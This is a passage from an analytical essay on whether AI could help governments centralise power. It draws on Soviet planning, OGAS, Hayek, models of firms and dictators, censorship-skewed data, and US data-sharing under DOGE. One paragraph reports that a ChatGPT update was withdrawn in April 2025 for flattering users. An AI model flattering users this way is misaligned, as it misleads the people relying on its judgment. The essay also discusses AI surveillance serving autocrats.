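If Hitler's habits caused the disorder in Germany, Stalin, who read his papers, should have had a more united government. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, historians gained access to millions of its secret files, and *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison, 2005) surveys what they found about the economy. Historians find no disagreement over basic policy in the Politburo, the small committee that led the Communist Party, after Stalin defeated his last rivals around 1930. From about 1932 he had his way on every matter. He could stop the Great Terror, the mass arrests and executions of 1937 and 1938, with a single memorandum.

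Even Stalin's top officials fought for their own departments. Sergo Ordzhonikidze led a campaign against disloyal factory managers as head of the party's control commission, but became the managers' keenest defender after Stalin made him minister of heavy industry. Lazar Kaganovich spoke for the interests of the whole state while he oversaw transport for the party, but demanded more rails and money as soon as he became transport minister. Stalin had picked both men for their loyalty and complained bitterly about this kind of behaviour. They evidently took on the interests of whichever post they held, since both changed sides when they changed jobs.

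The centre also had trouble finding out how much its factories could produce. A factory director who missed the monthly target by one percentage point could lose a bonus worth 20 to 50% of his basic salary, so directors had reason to understate capacity and ask for more materials than they needed. One supply official described branches of industry that had met 102% of their targets with 40% of the supplies they had requested. He suspected they were using stocks left over from the year before, but in that year's report he found that they had met 103% of their targets, again with 40% of the supplies. When a Soviet plant began producing motor vehicles in 1933, it asked to keep the whole year's output for itself.

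Soviet ministries behaved like their factories. They proposed modest targets to Gosplan, the state planning commission, and quietly set harder ones for their own plants. They avoided showing Gosplan the plans of individual enterprises, sometimes citing national security. In 1935 military shipbuilders ignored orders from the highest state authority, saying the orders interfered with defence.

Managers could also lie by adding imaginary goods to their production reports. Harrison (2009), in *Forging Success*, studies this practice, which was common enough to have its own Russian word, *pripiski*. A customer would notice that the goods had not arrived, so the supplier usually needed the customer to join in the lie. In 1946 the government issued a secret decree against the practice, and courts held 160 trials under it by the following June. Moscow also ordered the republics to report every month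 on how they were enforcing the decree, but several never did.

The best-known case began in 1958, when Nikita Khrushchev, by then the Soviet leader, promised that the country would soon eat as much meat per person as the United States. Aleksei Larionov, the party chief in the province of Riazan, made extravagant promises to help. His province slaughtered much of its livestock, including horses. Officials counted some meat several times as it moved between provinces, and counted future deliveries as already made. When Larionov could no longer keep up his promises, he shot himself, and the affair became a public scandal in January 1961.

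It is hard to tell how typical this was. Former Soviet officials told Western researchers that small falsifications were everywhere but large ones were rare. The party's control commission investigated only 101 complaints of such fraud between 1943 and 1962, but successful fraud would not have led to a complaint.

Stalin himself caused some of the confusion. Historians who searched the ministries' files found only one finalised annual plan, for light industry in 1939. The others were all drafts that almost any superior could change. Gregory and Harrison argue that Stalin disliked fixed rules because they would have limited his freedom to move resources. Managers who expected their plans to change hid reserves and delayed sending information, which made the next plan worse. In 1946 the aviation minister complained that it would be better to have one plan than to change it twenty times.

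Stalin's power also left him with too much work. His subordinates could avoid blame by deciding nothing, so they sent even trivial questions up to him, a problem that Gregory and Harrison call the "dictator's curse". One Politburo meeting in 1932 had 171 items on its agenda, and in 1934 Stalin spent about 1,700 hours in official meetings. He once wrote angrily to his colleagues that their papers were piled up to his chest and that they should decide for themselves. A few weeks later he scolded them for not following his distribution of tractors exactly.

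Secrecy divided the Soviet government further. Between 1930 and 1941 it published almost 4,000 decrees and issued more than 28,000 secret ones. Only a handful of people were allowed to know about over 5,000 of the secret decrees. The rules on secrecy were especially secret, which made them hard to enforce. In 1949 Moscow guarded the locations of its labour camps so closely that the camps could hardly deal with suppliers or banks without revealing a state secret. Officials met repeatedly and drafted many solutions but never adopted one, according to a Hoover Institution summary of Harrison's research on the case.

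Stalin did try to get honest information. He made Gosplan responsible for telling him the truth, not for results, so it had less reason to lie. This helped, but Gosplan could check only a little of what the ministries reported, and its honesty made it enemies. Nikolai Voznesensky, its head in the 1940s, was one of Stalin's favourites until rivals turned Stalin against him, and Stalin had him shot.

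Stalin still got much of what he most wanted from the economy. Output doubled between 1928 and 1937 while investment quadrupled, and the Soviet Union went on to defeat Germany and build nuclear weapons. As in the wartime United States, the centre did best when it had a few clear priorities.

### A network for the planned economy

Several Soviet scientists thought computers could give the centre the information it lacked. In 1959 the military engineer Anatoly Kitov proposed linking computers in large factories and government agencies to manage the whole economy. According to *A lost cyber utopia* (2020), Kitov never won Khrushchev's support. Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kiev, took up the idea in 1962. His version became known as OGAS, the Russian initials for a national automated system that would collect and process information.

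Glushkov planned a main computer centre in Moscow, about 200 more in large cities, and as many as 20,000 smaller sites in factories and offices, all linked by telephone lines. Factories would send in production figures as they worked, so planners could see shortages early enough to change their orders. Users would also be able to reach other parts of the network without going through Moscow. Benjamin Peters, a historian of the project, told the BBC in *Why the forgotten Soviet internet was doomed from the start* (2016) that it was meant to manage "all the information flows in the command economy".

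The network would have exposed every ministry to every other, and an agency had to run it. The Central Statistical Administration already collected the country's economic data and saw no need for a competitor. Gosplan also claimed the role, and the two agencies argued over the design for years. The finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, opposed the full project when it came before the Politburo in 1970. The Politburo refused to pay for a national network but approved a smaller programme of separate computer centres.

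Ministries were willing to use computers. Glushkov and Kitov built a management system for the radio industry's ministry, and nine defence ministries used it as a model for their own. In the 1970s many ministries bought systems to control their own factories. Glushkov had wanted to use computers to join the ministries, but most of these systems could not exchange data, and they ended up strengthening the boundaries between ministries.

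Peters (2016), in *How Not to Network a Nation*, attributes the Soviet Union's failure to build a national computer network to officials who, beneath the formal hierarchy, competed for money and territory like private firms. Meanwhile, American researchers cooperated on the forerunner of the internet with generous state funding, so each side behaved as people would expect the other to. Gerovitch (2008), in *InterNyet*, puts more weight on who controlled the technology. The scientists hoped to reform the government with a tool "whose uses the government itself defined", and officials chose uses that did not reduce their own power.

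There were other reasons to refuse. Glushkov himself warned that OGAS would cost more than the space and nuclear programmes together. Soviet computers were scarce, telephone lines were poor, and some economists wanted to spend the money on market reforms instead. The ministries were keen on their own systems, which suggests that cost was not the only objection, but nobody can say whether a cheaper network would have been approved.

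OGAS is evidence that agencies can block or divide a technology meant to unify them, at least when the leadership won't overrule them. The Politburo of 1970 governed largely by consensus, whereas Stalin might have forced the network through. OGAS is much weaker evidence about AI that does officials' work. It would have relied on figures from managers with bonuses to protect, who could have lied to a computer as easily as to a clerk. An AI system that ran the factory's accounts would replace the person with the reason to lie, which no version of OGAS would have done. The Soviet Union also never built OGAS, so the case isn't evidence of how well a unifying technology works once a state has installed it.

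### Mass killing by divided governments

Although these governments were badly divided, they killed and imprisoned people on a scale few others have matched. The Nazis and their helpers murdered about six million Jews and millions of other people. Gregory and Harrison report that between 5.5 and 6.5 million people died in the Soviet famine of 1932 and 1933. From 1940 to mid-1955, Soviet courts passed 35.8 million sentences in a country of roughly 100 million adults, though some people received more than one. The courts sent 15.1 million people to prison or labour camps and had a quarter of a million executed.

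Control was incomplete even then. In 1947 eight industrial ministries recorded almost a third of a million people leaving their jobs illegally, but fewer than 55,000 convictions for it. Managers hid absences to keep workers' goodwill, and rural police sheltered young people who had run away from factories.

The state could do great harm without knowing much or coordinating well. In 1932 Soviet leaders did not know how much grain the new collective farms could spare and could not make them grow more, but they could still take the grain and punish hungry farmers who stole some back. Gregory and Harrison side with historians who blame the famine on bungling, while others believe Stalin used it deliberately against Ukraine. On either view, the leaders needed control over the grain and the people guarding it, not an efficient government.

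During the Great Terror, Moscow gave regional police forces quotas of people to arrest. When officers could not find enough guilty people, they forced innocent people to confess and treated trivial differences in behaviour as evidence of guilt. Factory managers also met production targets with false reports, which made the economy less productive, but in the Terror false reports made the killing worse.

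A government also doesn't have to reconcile its many aims to persecute people. The Nazi regime could coordinate one programme closely while the rest of the government stayed in disorder. Its agencies could disagree about who counted as German and where to send deportees, as long as none of them defended the victims. Murdering the Jews of Europe required railways, diplomats and police to work together, so Himmler's deputy Reinhard Heydrich called senior officials to a meeting in the Berlin suburb of Wannsee in January 1942 and secured their cooperation.

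A state can therefore cause a catastrophe without meeting all six conditions of the strong claim. That makes AI that loosens only one or two of the old limits more worrying than the history of bureaucratic failure might suggest. But the divisions also did some good. The historian Oleg Khlevniuk, whom Gregory and Harrison quote, argues that competition between departments could limit "the destructive consequences of hyper-centralization". Regional party leaders usually fought to reduce Moscow's grain demands. Gregory and Harrison describe the Ukrainian party leader as a rare exception who put the state's interests ahead of his region's, and millions of people in Ukraine starved. His choice was one of several causes of the famine, but AI officials with singular loyalty would make the same choice in every region.

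## Whether the centre could know enough

Soviet leaders could seize grain without knowing how much the farms could spare. To run farms, schools and families tolerably well from the capital, they would have needed to know far more about society and about what their own officials were doing. Sometimes the people who have such knowledge can't pass it on because they have never put it into words, or it is out of date by the time it arrives. Sometimes they could pass it on but keep quiet because the truth would get them into trouble.

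### Hayek and the planning board

In the 1920s and 1930s, economists argued about whether a socialist government could run an economy without markets. Ludwig von Mises said it could not, because if nobody bought or sold factories, there would be no prices to show what a factory was worth. Oskar Lange and Abba Lerner replied that a planning board could set the prices itself and correct them when goods ran short. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek asked how the board would find out what it needed to know.

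Hayek thought the centre could never know enough. He argued that most useful facts are scattered among people who each know a little about their own surroundings. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and a storekeeper knows of surplus stock that would cover a break in supplies. Such facts change so fast that they lose much of their value while a central office is collecting them. Statistics also group together things that differ in quality or location, and a decision may depend on those differences.

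Hayek argued that markets let people use one another's knowledge without gathering it in one place. When a mine closes and tin becomes scarce, its price rises and firms use less of it, even if nobody there has heard about the closure. He concluded that decisions should be left to the people who know the circumstances.

He was writing about economies, but governments depend on the same kind of local knowledge. A village policeman may know that shouting from one house is harmless but silence from another is a bad sign. He would struggle to put this on a form, and his superiors would lose it if they moved him to another village.

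Computers have revived the hope that central planning could work. In 2016 Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, predicted that access to data would make the planned economy "increasingly big", according to Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning*, an essay that disputes the idea.

### A model of who should decide

The economists Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, put the case against Hayek in mathematical form. They assume AI that can do all the mental work people do. Their model describes a firm, such as a small chain of cafés, with a headquarters and two local managers. Either the managers or the headquarters can own the cafés. Everyone can put in effort that no contract could specify beforehand, such as learning what the neighbourhood likes to eat.

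Afterwards the two managers and headquarters divide the proceeds using the Shapley value, which gives each of them the average of what they add over all the orders in which the three could join. The managers can cooperate only through headquarters. When a manager decides whether to work harder, she therefore puts a weight of one third on what her effort adds when all three cooperate, one sixth on what it adds when she works only with headquarters, and one half on what it adds when she works by herself.

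The result depends on two numbers. The coordination multiplier, λ, measures how much more valuable effort becomes when the people cooperating control both cafés and can run them together. Local autonomy, α, is the share of the value of a manager's effort that she could still produce without headquarters.

Suppose that an extra week of a manager's effort adds 60 dollars when she and headquarters work together with only her café, and that λ is 2. If headquarters owns both cafés, the same effort adds 120 dollars when they work together, and her one-sixth share is 20. She gets nothing for what she could do alone, because she has no café. If she owns her café, she gets one sixth of 60 dollars, which is 10, plus half of what her effort would add if she worked alone. When α is 0.2, it would add 12 dollars alone, and half of that brings her to 16. When α is 0.5, it would add 30, and half of that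 brings her to 25. These figures leave out the gain when all three cooperate, because it is the same whoever owns her café.

Central ownership therefore gives her more reason to work when α is 0.2 and less when α is 0.5. In general, it gives her more reason whenever λ is greater than 1 + 3α, which is 1.6 when α is 0.2 and 2.5 when α is 0.5. Headquarters always has at least as much reason to invest when it owns the cafés, so central ownership can be better even when λ is somewhat below these thresholds.

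Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then add Hayek's point to the model by assuming that a café is useless to anyone who lacks its manager's local knowledge, and that she can't pass this knowledge on. When headquarters works with one manager, it now gains nothing from owning the other café, because neither of them knows how to run it. The manager's return under central ownership falls to 10 dollars, however large λ is.

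| Case (λ = 2) | Manager's return if headquarters owns both cafés | Manager's return if she owns her café |
|---|---|---|
| α = 0.2, knowledge can move | 20 | 16 |
| α = 0.5, knowledge can move | 20 | 25 |
| α = 0.2, knowledge stays with her | 10 | 16 |
| α = 0.5, knowledge stays with her | 10 | 25 |

AI is supposed to move firms from the bottom half of the table to the top half. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point out that software can now read old paper records and learn from recordings and transcripts how skilled people do things they cannot explain. It also finds patterns nobody knew about, such as signs of fraud in millions of payments. Once headquarters can copy what a manager knows, it can take over both the café and the knowledge.

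Headquarters must also be able to process all the information it receives. If it can process information from only K of N similar branches, the condition for central ownership becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With 100 branches and α at 0.2, λ must be above 12 if headquarters can handle ten branches, about 2.4 if it can handle 50, and 1.2 if it can handle all of them. AI's speed should matter most here, since a system that reads a thousand pages at once can attend to many more branches than an executive can.

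### What firms have done

Some firms centralised in this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a computer system and used it to tell each shop when to mix dough, which biscuits to bake and when to hand out free samples. Its co-founder Debbi Fields said the manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart linked its stores to head office by satellite from 1987, and central staff then decided what each store would stock.

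Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add evidence from whole industries. The four largest American retailers had less than 15% of sales in the 1970s and now have more than 40%, and firms that spend heavily on information technology tend to grow larger. But a big firm can let its branches make their own decisions, so this growth doesn't show that decisions moved to the centre. Retailers may also have grown for reasons other than information technology, such as cheap imports or easier borrowing.

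Research on who makes decisions inside firms is more mixed. In a 2014 study of American and European manufacturers, Nicholas Bloom, Luis Garicano, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen found that plant managers tended to have more freedom where software gave them better information, and less where networks made it easy to communicate with head office. They argued that people who can find things out for themselves ask their superiors less often, whereas easier communication makes it simpler to refer problems upwards. AI improves both information and communication, so it could move decisions either towards the centre or away from it.

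All this concerns earlier technology. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say future research should ask whether firms that adopt AI go on to centralise their decisions. Until someone answers that question, the case that AI centralises decisions rests mostly on the model and on AI's resemblance to older computer systems.

### From cafés to ministries

The model is hard to apply to a state. Its three parties choose the arrangement that makes them richest together, but a ruler may take control of something because an independent owner could finance a rival, even if output falls. The model is also about the effort people make when they might leave with something valuable, and a tax inspector can't take the tax office with her. She might work hard for a pension or from a sense of duty, but the model includes neither motive.

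The managers in the model also hand over their knowledge as soon as technology allows it. A real manager may realise that headquarters will no longer need to bargain with her once the system has learned her job, which gives her a reason to teach it badly. The state could record her at work without asking, but this would probably capture her routines and miss what she does only in unusual cases.

Walmart's success is weaker evidence for central planning than it looks. Its planners learn what people want because customers can shop elsewhere, and they learn what goods cost because suppliers have other buyers. A government that owned every shop and fixed every price could collect the same sales records, but these would show only what people bought from the goods on offer. The government's planners would have more data than Lange and Lerner imagined, but would lack the market prices that give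 Walmart's data much of their meaning.

Avi Goldfarb, an economist at the University of Toronto, objects that knowledge can also flow outwards. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that much of what makes a franchise work is already at headquarters, including marketing skill and knowledge of supply chains, while many local decisions follow a manual. A café owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage her stock without joining a chain at all. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI can move knowledge outwards in this way, though they expect centralisation to prevail where coordination matters a lot.

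Goldfarb also expects AI to spread widely, as personal computers did. By late 2024, 40% of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI. He has doubts that a model of firms can support conclusions about command economies, but says that anyone who draws them should take the opposite possibility just as seriously.

His reply works better for firms than for states, because a province generally can't leave its country the way a franchisee can leave a company it no longer needs. An authoritarian government can also decide who may use the best systems. Still, a provincial governor with capable AI could draft his own budget or find the flaws in a ministry's plan, and might depend less on experts in the capital. Giving the whole government better tools would therefore also strengthen the officials the centre has to control.

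It is uncertain whether AI will spread so widely. The economist Daron Acemoglu gave about a 30% chance that competition will keep the makers of the main AI models from dominating, though he admitted to making up the number (*Daron Acemoglu on Liberalism, Automation, and the Educated Elite*, Conversations with Tyler podcast, July 2026). The interviewer, Tyler Cowen, thought this far more likely because cheap open models were already close behind the best ones. He added that such models might centralise knowledge without centralising power. This is true to an extent, since millions of people can use the same model for their own purposes.

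Three years earlier, Acemoglu (2023) had defended part of Hayek's argument in a column on AI and central planning. He stressed that Hayek meant knowledge that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics", and concluded that even an all-powerful language model could not handle it. This seems to claim too much. Hayek's planners had to reduce everything to tables, which meant lumping unlike things together. A language model can work directly with much that could not enter statistics in 1945, such as a policeman's notes, a recorded conversation or a photograph of a broken machine.

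Acemoglu is more convincing when he says that Hayek cared about how people create knowledge as well as how they use it. A mechanic may try an odd way of arranging her tools and find that it saves an hour a day. A central system could not have collected that knowledge before she tried it, because nobody had it yet. The system could order experiments, but somebody would have to think of them, and people with different hunches will probably think of more than one planner does. AI agents could supply some of that variety if the centre allowed them to disagree and try different things, although it would then give up some of its unity.

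Brynjolfsson and Hitzig point to a related limit, the many rare situations for which little or no data exists. They expect this limit to shrink as AI learns to generalise from fewer examples, but they allow that AI could also make the world harder to predict by creating new situations. If shops, farmers and smugglers all used AI to change their plans every hour, the centre would have to follow a society that moved much faster than the one Hayek described. They also concede that local decision-making may have the advantage in turbulent periods.

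### What people hide from rulers

On 21 December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, the dictator of Romania, addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled in a Bucharest square. People had cheered him there in 1968, but this time they jeered, and film of the speech shows his shock. He and his wife were executed four days later.

The economist Ronald Wintrobe called Ceaușescu's problem the dictator's dilemma. The more people fear a ruler, the less they tell him what they think, and so the more reason he has to feel insecure. Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues examine this in *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?* (2024), using a model in which neither the ruler nor his opponents know whether he is popular. The public shows support if he is popular. It may also show support if he isn't, and does so more often the more repressive he is.

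Suppose everyone, including the ruler, starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that he is popular, and that a popular ruler always gets cheers. Under mild repression, an unpopular ruler might still get cheers 10% of the time, so cheering raises the estimate to 87% (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1)). Under harsh repression, he might get them 90% of the time, so the same cheering raises the estimate only to 43%, and he learns almost nothing from it.

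But repression also makes it cheaper to put down a revolt, because the ruler is already paying the police. In the model, a very repressive ruler sends them out whatever the crowd does, and survives. A moderately repressive ruler may decide that the cheering is real and not send them, and sometimes he is wrong, as Ceaușescu was. Gehlbach and colleagues also stress that fear keeps the government's opponents from knowing about each other. People who hate the government may not rise against it because they think they are alone.

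Rulers have found ways to learn a little without allowing free speech. They can hold elections that are managed but not completely faked, so that a win carries some information. China's leaders have long received confidential news reports that ordinary readers never see. AI surveillance might go further by showing the ruler who is discontented while leaving the discontented unaware of each other. In the model's terms, he would then know when to mobilise, but his opponents would not know when to challenge him.

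People seem to tell machines things they would hide from officials. They type their illnesses, debts and doubts into search engines and chatbots, and a state that could read all of it would learn a great deal. But people might confide less once they knew the state was reading. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that readers looked up terrorism-related Wikipedia articles markedly less often after Edward Snowden's 2013 disclosures about American surveillance, even though most of them lived in countries where nobody would have arrested them for it.

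### Machine learning on distorted data

If people and officials have already distorted the records, a system that learns from those records will learn the distortions too. This is the main point of *Spirals of Delusion* (Farrell, Newman and Wallace, 2022), an essay by three political scientists in *Foreign Affairs*. The essay compares governments to systems that correct themselves through feedback. In a democracy, voters, newspapers and opposition parties tell the government when a policy has gone wrong. Autocrats have silenced most of these critics, so software that measures public opinion without elections is very attractive to them.

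Farrell and colleagues think the leader will be disappointed, because his beliefs influence what the software measures, what it counts as success and how officials read the results. The data then reflect his own assumptions but look like independent confirmation. In a democracy, people harmed by a biased system can protest or sue, so somebody may notice the error. In an autocracy, the software and the officials who check it may share the same prejudice.

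A system that predicts where dissidents live can repeat the bias of the police whose arrests it learns from. Suppose two districts have equally many dissidents, but the police made 60 of last year's 100 arrests in the first district because they distrusted its people. A program that learns from those arrests sends 60% of the officers there. If each officer makes as many arrests in one district as in the other, 60 of the next 100 arrests will again be in the first district, and the prediction will seem correct every year.

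An official who suspected this could send some officers to places chosen at random and compare the results. This would take few resources, and even fewer with modern AI. But it would work only if someone wanted to discover that the leadership was wrong about the first district and felt safe reporting it.

Xi Jinping presented China's campaign against rural poverty as a triumph of data and smart technology, but it shows how officials can corrupt a measure that the centre cares about. According to Farrell and colleagues, some officials moved people out of their village homes into city apartments to improve the poverty figures. The resettled families later fell back into poverty, and Xi came to doubt whether uniform numerical targets were wise. The data were accurate in a narrow sense, since the families really had moved, but they still misled the centre until Xi eventually found out.

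Censorship distorts data before any official handles them. In 2021 Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts compared language software trained on Baidu Baike, a Chinese encyclopaedia subject to state censorship, with software trained on the Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. Such software learns which words tend to occur in similar contexts. The version trained on Wikipedia placed "democracy" closer to favourable words such as "stability", while the version trained on Baidu Baike placed it closer to "chaos". When Yang and Roberts used the two versions to judge the tone of news headlines, the results differed on political subjects.

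Censors delete some of what people write, and fear keeps people from writing other things at all. In a later paper on what he calls the digital dictator's dilemma, Yang reports that AI for censorship in China became less accurate where there had been more censorship and repression before. Accuracy fell most in political crises, when people suddenly said things they had been keeping to themselves. Adding more data of the same kind helped little, but adding text from freer countries improved the results. If Yang is right, repressive states can use knowledge that open societies produce, and they would all be worse informed if there were no open societies.

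These findings are a warning about using AI naively. A government could train its own analysts' system on uncensored text and censor only the public version. Current language models also learn from far more material than the encyclopaedia-trained software of 2021 did. A model trained this way would learn what "democracy" means, but it still would not tell the government what people in a particular town now think of their mayor if they have stopped mentioning him.

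### Loyal advisers and competent ones

A ruler also needs somebody to bring her bad news. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, use a model to explain why rulers surround themselves with people who are bad at this. In their model, a ruler is sometimes vulnerable but can't tell when. Caution has drawbacks, so she wants to be careful only when she has to be. She appoints an adviser to find out whether she is vulnerable, and chooses how competent he is.

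An adviser who learns that the ruler is vulnerable can lie and tell her she is safe. If she then takes a risk and loses power, the opposition rewards him. If he was wrong about her vulnerability and she survives, she punishes him. A competent adviser is surer of his information, so he risks less by betraying her.

Suppose the ruler is vulnerable half the time and the punishment for betrayal is nine times the adviser's wage for honesty. An adviser whose information is right 60% of the time will betray her only for a reward of more than about 7.7 times his wage. If his information is right 90% of the time, a little over twice his wage is enough. Because the ruler doesn't know what the opposition would pay him, a more able adviser is more dangerous to her.

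How much she minds this depends on what will happen to her if she loses power. A ruler who has executed opponents can expect her successor to execute her, so she puts survival above good advice and appoints someone less able. Egorov and Sonin describe this as a vicious circle. Killing an opponent makes a challenge less likely in the near future but raises the stakes of every later one, and the ruler ends up surrounded by loyal people who understand little. She then makes serious mistakes even when nobody is trying to betray her.

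They illustrate this with Vladimir Putin, who has given high government posts to as many as seven of his former bodyguards. They write that before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, he ignored experts who did not support the plan. But they chose their examples because the decisions were disastrous, and the model doesn't show how common the pattern is. One exception they mention is Francisco Franco, who brought able economic reformers into the Spanish government in the late 1950s, about twenty years into his rule. They note that he had sharply reduced repression by then, which fits their theory. Other researchers have suggested that a ruler can appoint a talented general and keep him short of money so that he isn't dangerous.

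AI could help a lot here, because the ruler's problem comes from the chance that the opposition will reward her adviser. A system with singular loyalty would have nothing to gain from the opposition, so she could make it as capable as she liked. If such a system existed, it would end the trade-off between loyalty and ability in advice, though she would still have to trust whoever built and maintained it. A frightened ruler would probably choose those engineers for their loyalty, and might get a worse system because of it.

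A loyal AI system may still tell a ruler what he wants to hear. Companies train chatbots partly on users' ratings, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because users and journalists complained publicly that it praised almost anything users wrote. A ruler might be the only user of his private system, and its engineers would have to decide whether to tell him that it agreed with him too much.

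### Measurements that bypass officials

The best reply to this is that the centre needn't rely on what people report. In 2007 Li Keqiang, then the party leader of a Chinese province and later the country's premier, told the American ambassador that official output figures were "man-made", according to a leaked diplomatic cable. He preferred to look at electricity use, rail freight and bank loans. A factory director can report steel that was never made, but it is harder to fake the electricity use, rail freight and payments that real production would involve. Satellites, cameras and electronic money now provide many more such records, and AI can compare them far faster than Li's staff could. But different agencies hold these records, so someone would still have to combine them.

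Local officials in China used to run the air pollution monitoring stations and had reason to report clean air. In the 2010s the central government introduced stations that sent their readings automatically. In *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (2022), Michael Greenstone, Guojun He, Ruixue Jia and Tong Liu compared the figures just before and after each city switched. The reported concentration of coarse particles rose by 35% immediately and stayed at the higher level. The air had hardly changed from one day to the next, so the old figures had been much too low.

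Officials then had a reason to interfere with the instruments. In 2016 environmental officials in Xi'an stuffed cotton yarn into monitoring equipment to filter the air it sampled, and a court later convicted them. A system that compared each station with its neighbours might have caught them sooner. The monitors are a clear success for the centre, and a reason not to assume that false reports are a permanent feature of government. But air pollution is easy to measure, because air contains a definite quantity of particles whether or not anyone wants to report it.

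Many of the facts a planner needs can't be recorded, because they concern what would have happened under other conditions. Soviet planners most wanted to know how much a factory could have produced if its director had tried harder, but a meter shows only how much it did produce. Payment records show what people bought at today's prices but give little evidence of what they would have bought if something better had been on sale. A camera can confirm that every pupil was in class, and a test can show what they remember, but neither can show whether a different teacher would have made them curious.

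The centre could find out some of these things by experiment. Online shops change a price for some customers and watch what they do, and a government could do the same with a tax or a school timetable in fifty towns. Experiments take time, and they work only for questions that someone has thought to ask. They also can't settle how much a quieter street is worth compared with a shorter journey to work. People disagree about such things, and the centre could not learn whose wishes to put first from more data on their behaviour.

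Political loyalty is especially hard to measure because what one person does depends on what others do. Someone may be willing to join a protest of ten thousand people but not of ten, and may not know this about himself until he sees the crowd. Surveillance cannot record a decision he has not yet made. East Germany had a huge network of informers, yet Gehlbach and colleagues cite Susanne Lohmann's argument that the extent of discontent became common knowledge only when people came out to protest.

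A ruler who only wants to stay in power can often tolerate such gaps in knowledge. He doesn't need to know what everyone believes if his systems can spot the few people who are organising others. Messages, payments and movements reveal organisers better than opinions. But to make people work well, teach honestly or believe what they recite, he would have to know whether their obedience was sincere, and the more he punished insincerity, the harder it would be to detect.

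## Whether separate agencies' records can be joined

The information one government agency wants is often already in another agency's files. Tax records show where a man works, public hospital records show what illnesses he has had, and border police records show when he last left the country. To combine these records, officials need legal authority to use them for a new purpose, a way to tell which records belong to the same person, data in compatible formats, and agencies willing to hand over their files. AI greatly reduces the work of matching and converting records, but it can't grant legal authority or make a reluctant agency more willing to share.

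### How officials join two files

Matching records is easy when every file uses the same number for the same person, but many files don't. The statisticians Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter worked out the standard method in 1969. For each detail, such as a surname, the method divides how often it agrees in two records of the same person by how often it agrees in records of different people. Agreement on a rare surname therefore counts for more than on a common one. If the details are independent, multiplying the ratios gives the strength of the evidence that both records describe one person.

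Suppose an official searches a file of 400 million records for someone's birth date and the last four digits of their identity number. If the birth dates are spread evenly over 40,000 days (about 110 years) and the digits have 10,000 possible values, on average one other person's record will match both by chance. Adding a surname that one person in a thousand has reduces this to one false match per thousand searches. That hardly matters to a clerk who looks up one applicant, but 50 million searches would produce 50,000 false matches, and officials would need first names or addresses to rule them out.

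Language models are good at joining records. They can recognise that two spellings may be the same name, read an address from a scanned form, and write a program that converts one agency's codes into another's. They may also make a joint database unnecessary. An AI agent with passwords to five agencies' systems could look up a person in each and write a summary, and do this for millions of people. The agencies wouldn't have to agree on a common format first, but they would still have to give the agent access.

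A perfect match can still give a wrong answer if the record is out of date. For example, the US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions, keeps a file that includes people's citizenship. An immigrant who becomes a citizen doesn't have to tell the agency until she wants a new card or claims a benefit, and software can't detect the change from that file alone.

### Why American agencies keep separate files

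In the 1960s, economists advising the American government proposed a National Data Center that would hold many agencies' records on computers, mainly for research. According to the federal judge Sooknanan (2026) in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security*, one of the economists, Carl Kaysen, told senators in 1967 that the centre would bring the agencies' data "into a single consistent body" and would probably identify people by their Social Security numbers. The public was outraged, Congress held hearings, and the plan was abandoned.

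Congress then passed the Privacy Act of 1974, which bars an agency from giving a person's record to another agency without the person's consent, except in listed circumstances. The most flexible exception is for a "routine use", a use compatible with the purpose for which the agency collected the record. Before an agency adds such a use, it must publish a notice and give the public 30 days to comment. Since 1988 agencies have also needed a written agreement before comparing files by computer. Congress specified that the 1988 law did not authorise a national data bank or the direct linking of agencies' systems.

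The US government's records are kept separate partly for the same reason as its powers, but the separation has never been complete. Agencies write their own lists of the "routine uses" for which they may share records, and Congress has ordered some exchanges itself. For example, it set up a national register of newly hired workers, which states have used since the 1990s to find parents who owe child support.

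### What the Trump administration joined

On 20 March 2025 President Trump signed an order against "information silos". According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), the order required agency heads to give federal officials full and prompt access to unclassified records and to let agencies share and consolidate them. Agency heads also had to obtain "unfettered access" to data from state programmes that receive federal money. But a president can't repeal the Privacy Act by order, and a later president can revoke this order. In December the House of Representatives' *H.R. 6749* (2025) proposed writing the order into statute.

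By then the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Trump had created on his first day in office and Elon Musk led at first, had gone into many agencies and asked for their databases. Career officials at the Social Security Administration (SSA) objected. A court opinion excerpted in Reason's *DOGE, the Social Security Administration, and How Inferior Courts Should Treat* (2026) describes a standoff in which some of them resigned and a new acting head then gave DOGE what it wanted. The president overcame the agency's resistance within weeks by changing who was in charge.

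Unions and a retirees' group sued over DOGE's access to Social Security data. In April 2025 a judge limited DOGE to anonymised data in most cases, but in June the Supreme Court suspended her order, and in April 2026 an appeals court cancelled it. MeriTalk's *Appeals Court Clears DOGE Access to SSA Data, New Privacy Concerns Mount* (2026) points out that neither court decided whether the access was lawful. Meanwhile the government had admitted that some of its earlier testimony was wrong. DOGE staff had used an unapproved server and might have exposed data on about 1,000 people. Later in April 2026 the trial judge let the unions demand evidence from the government, according to Law & Crime's *Unions notch discovery win in DOGE case*. In a separate case in 2025, appeal judges declined to keep DOGE out of the systems of the Treasury, the Department of Education and the government's personnel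 office.

Someone with access to several databases still has to join them, and may not understand them. In February 2025 Musk announced that Social Security's file listed millions of people over 100 as alive. The agency's inspector general had explained in 2023 that almost all of these people were dead but nobody had recorded their deaths, and that hardly any were receiving payments.

### Checking voters against Social Security records

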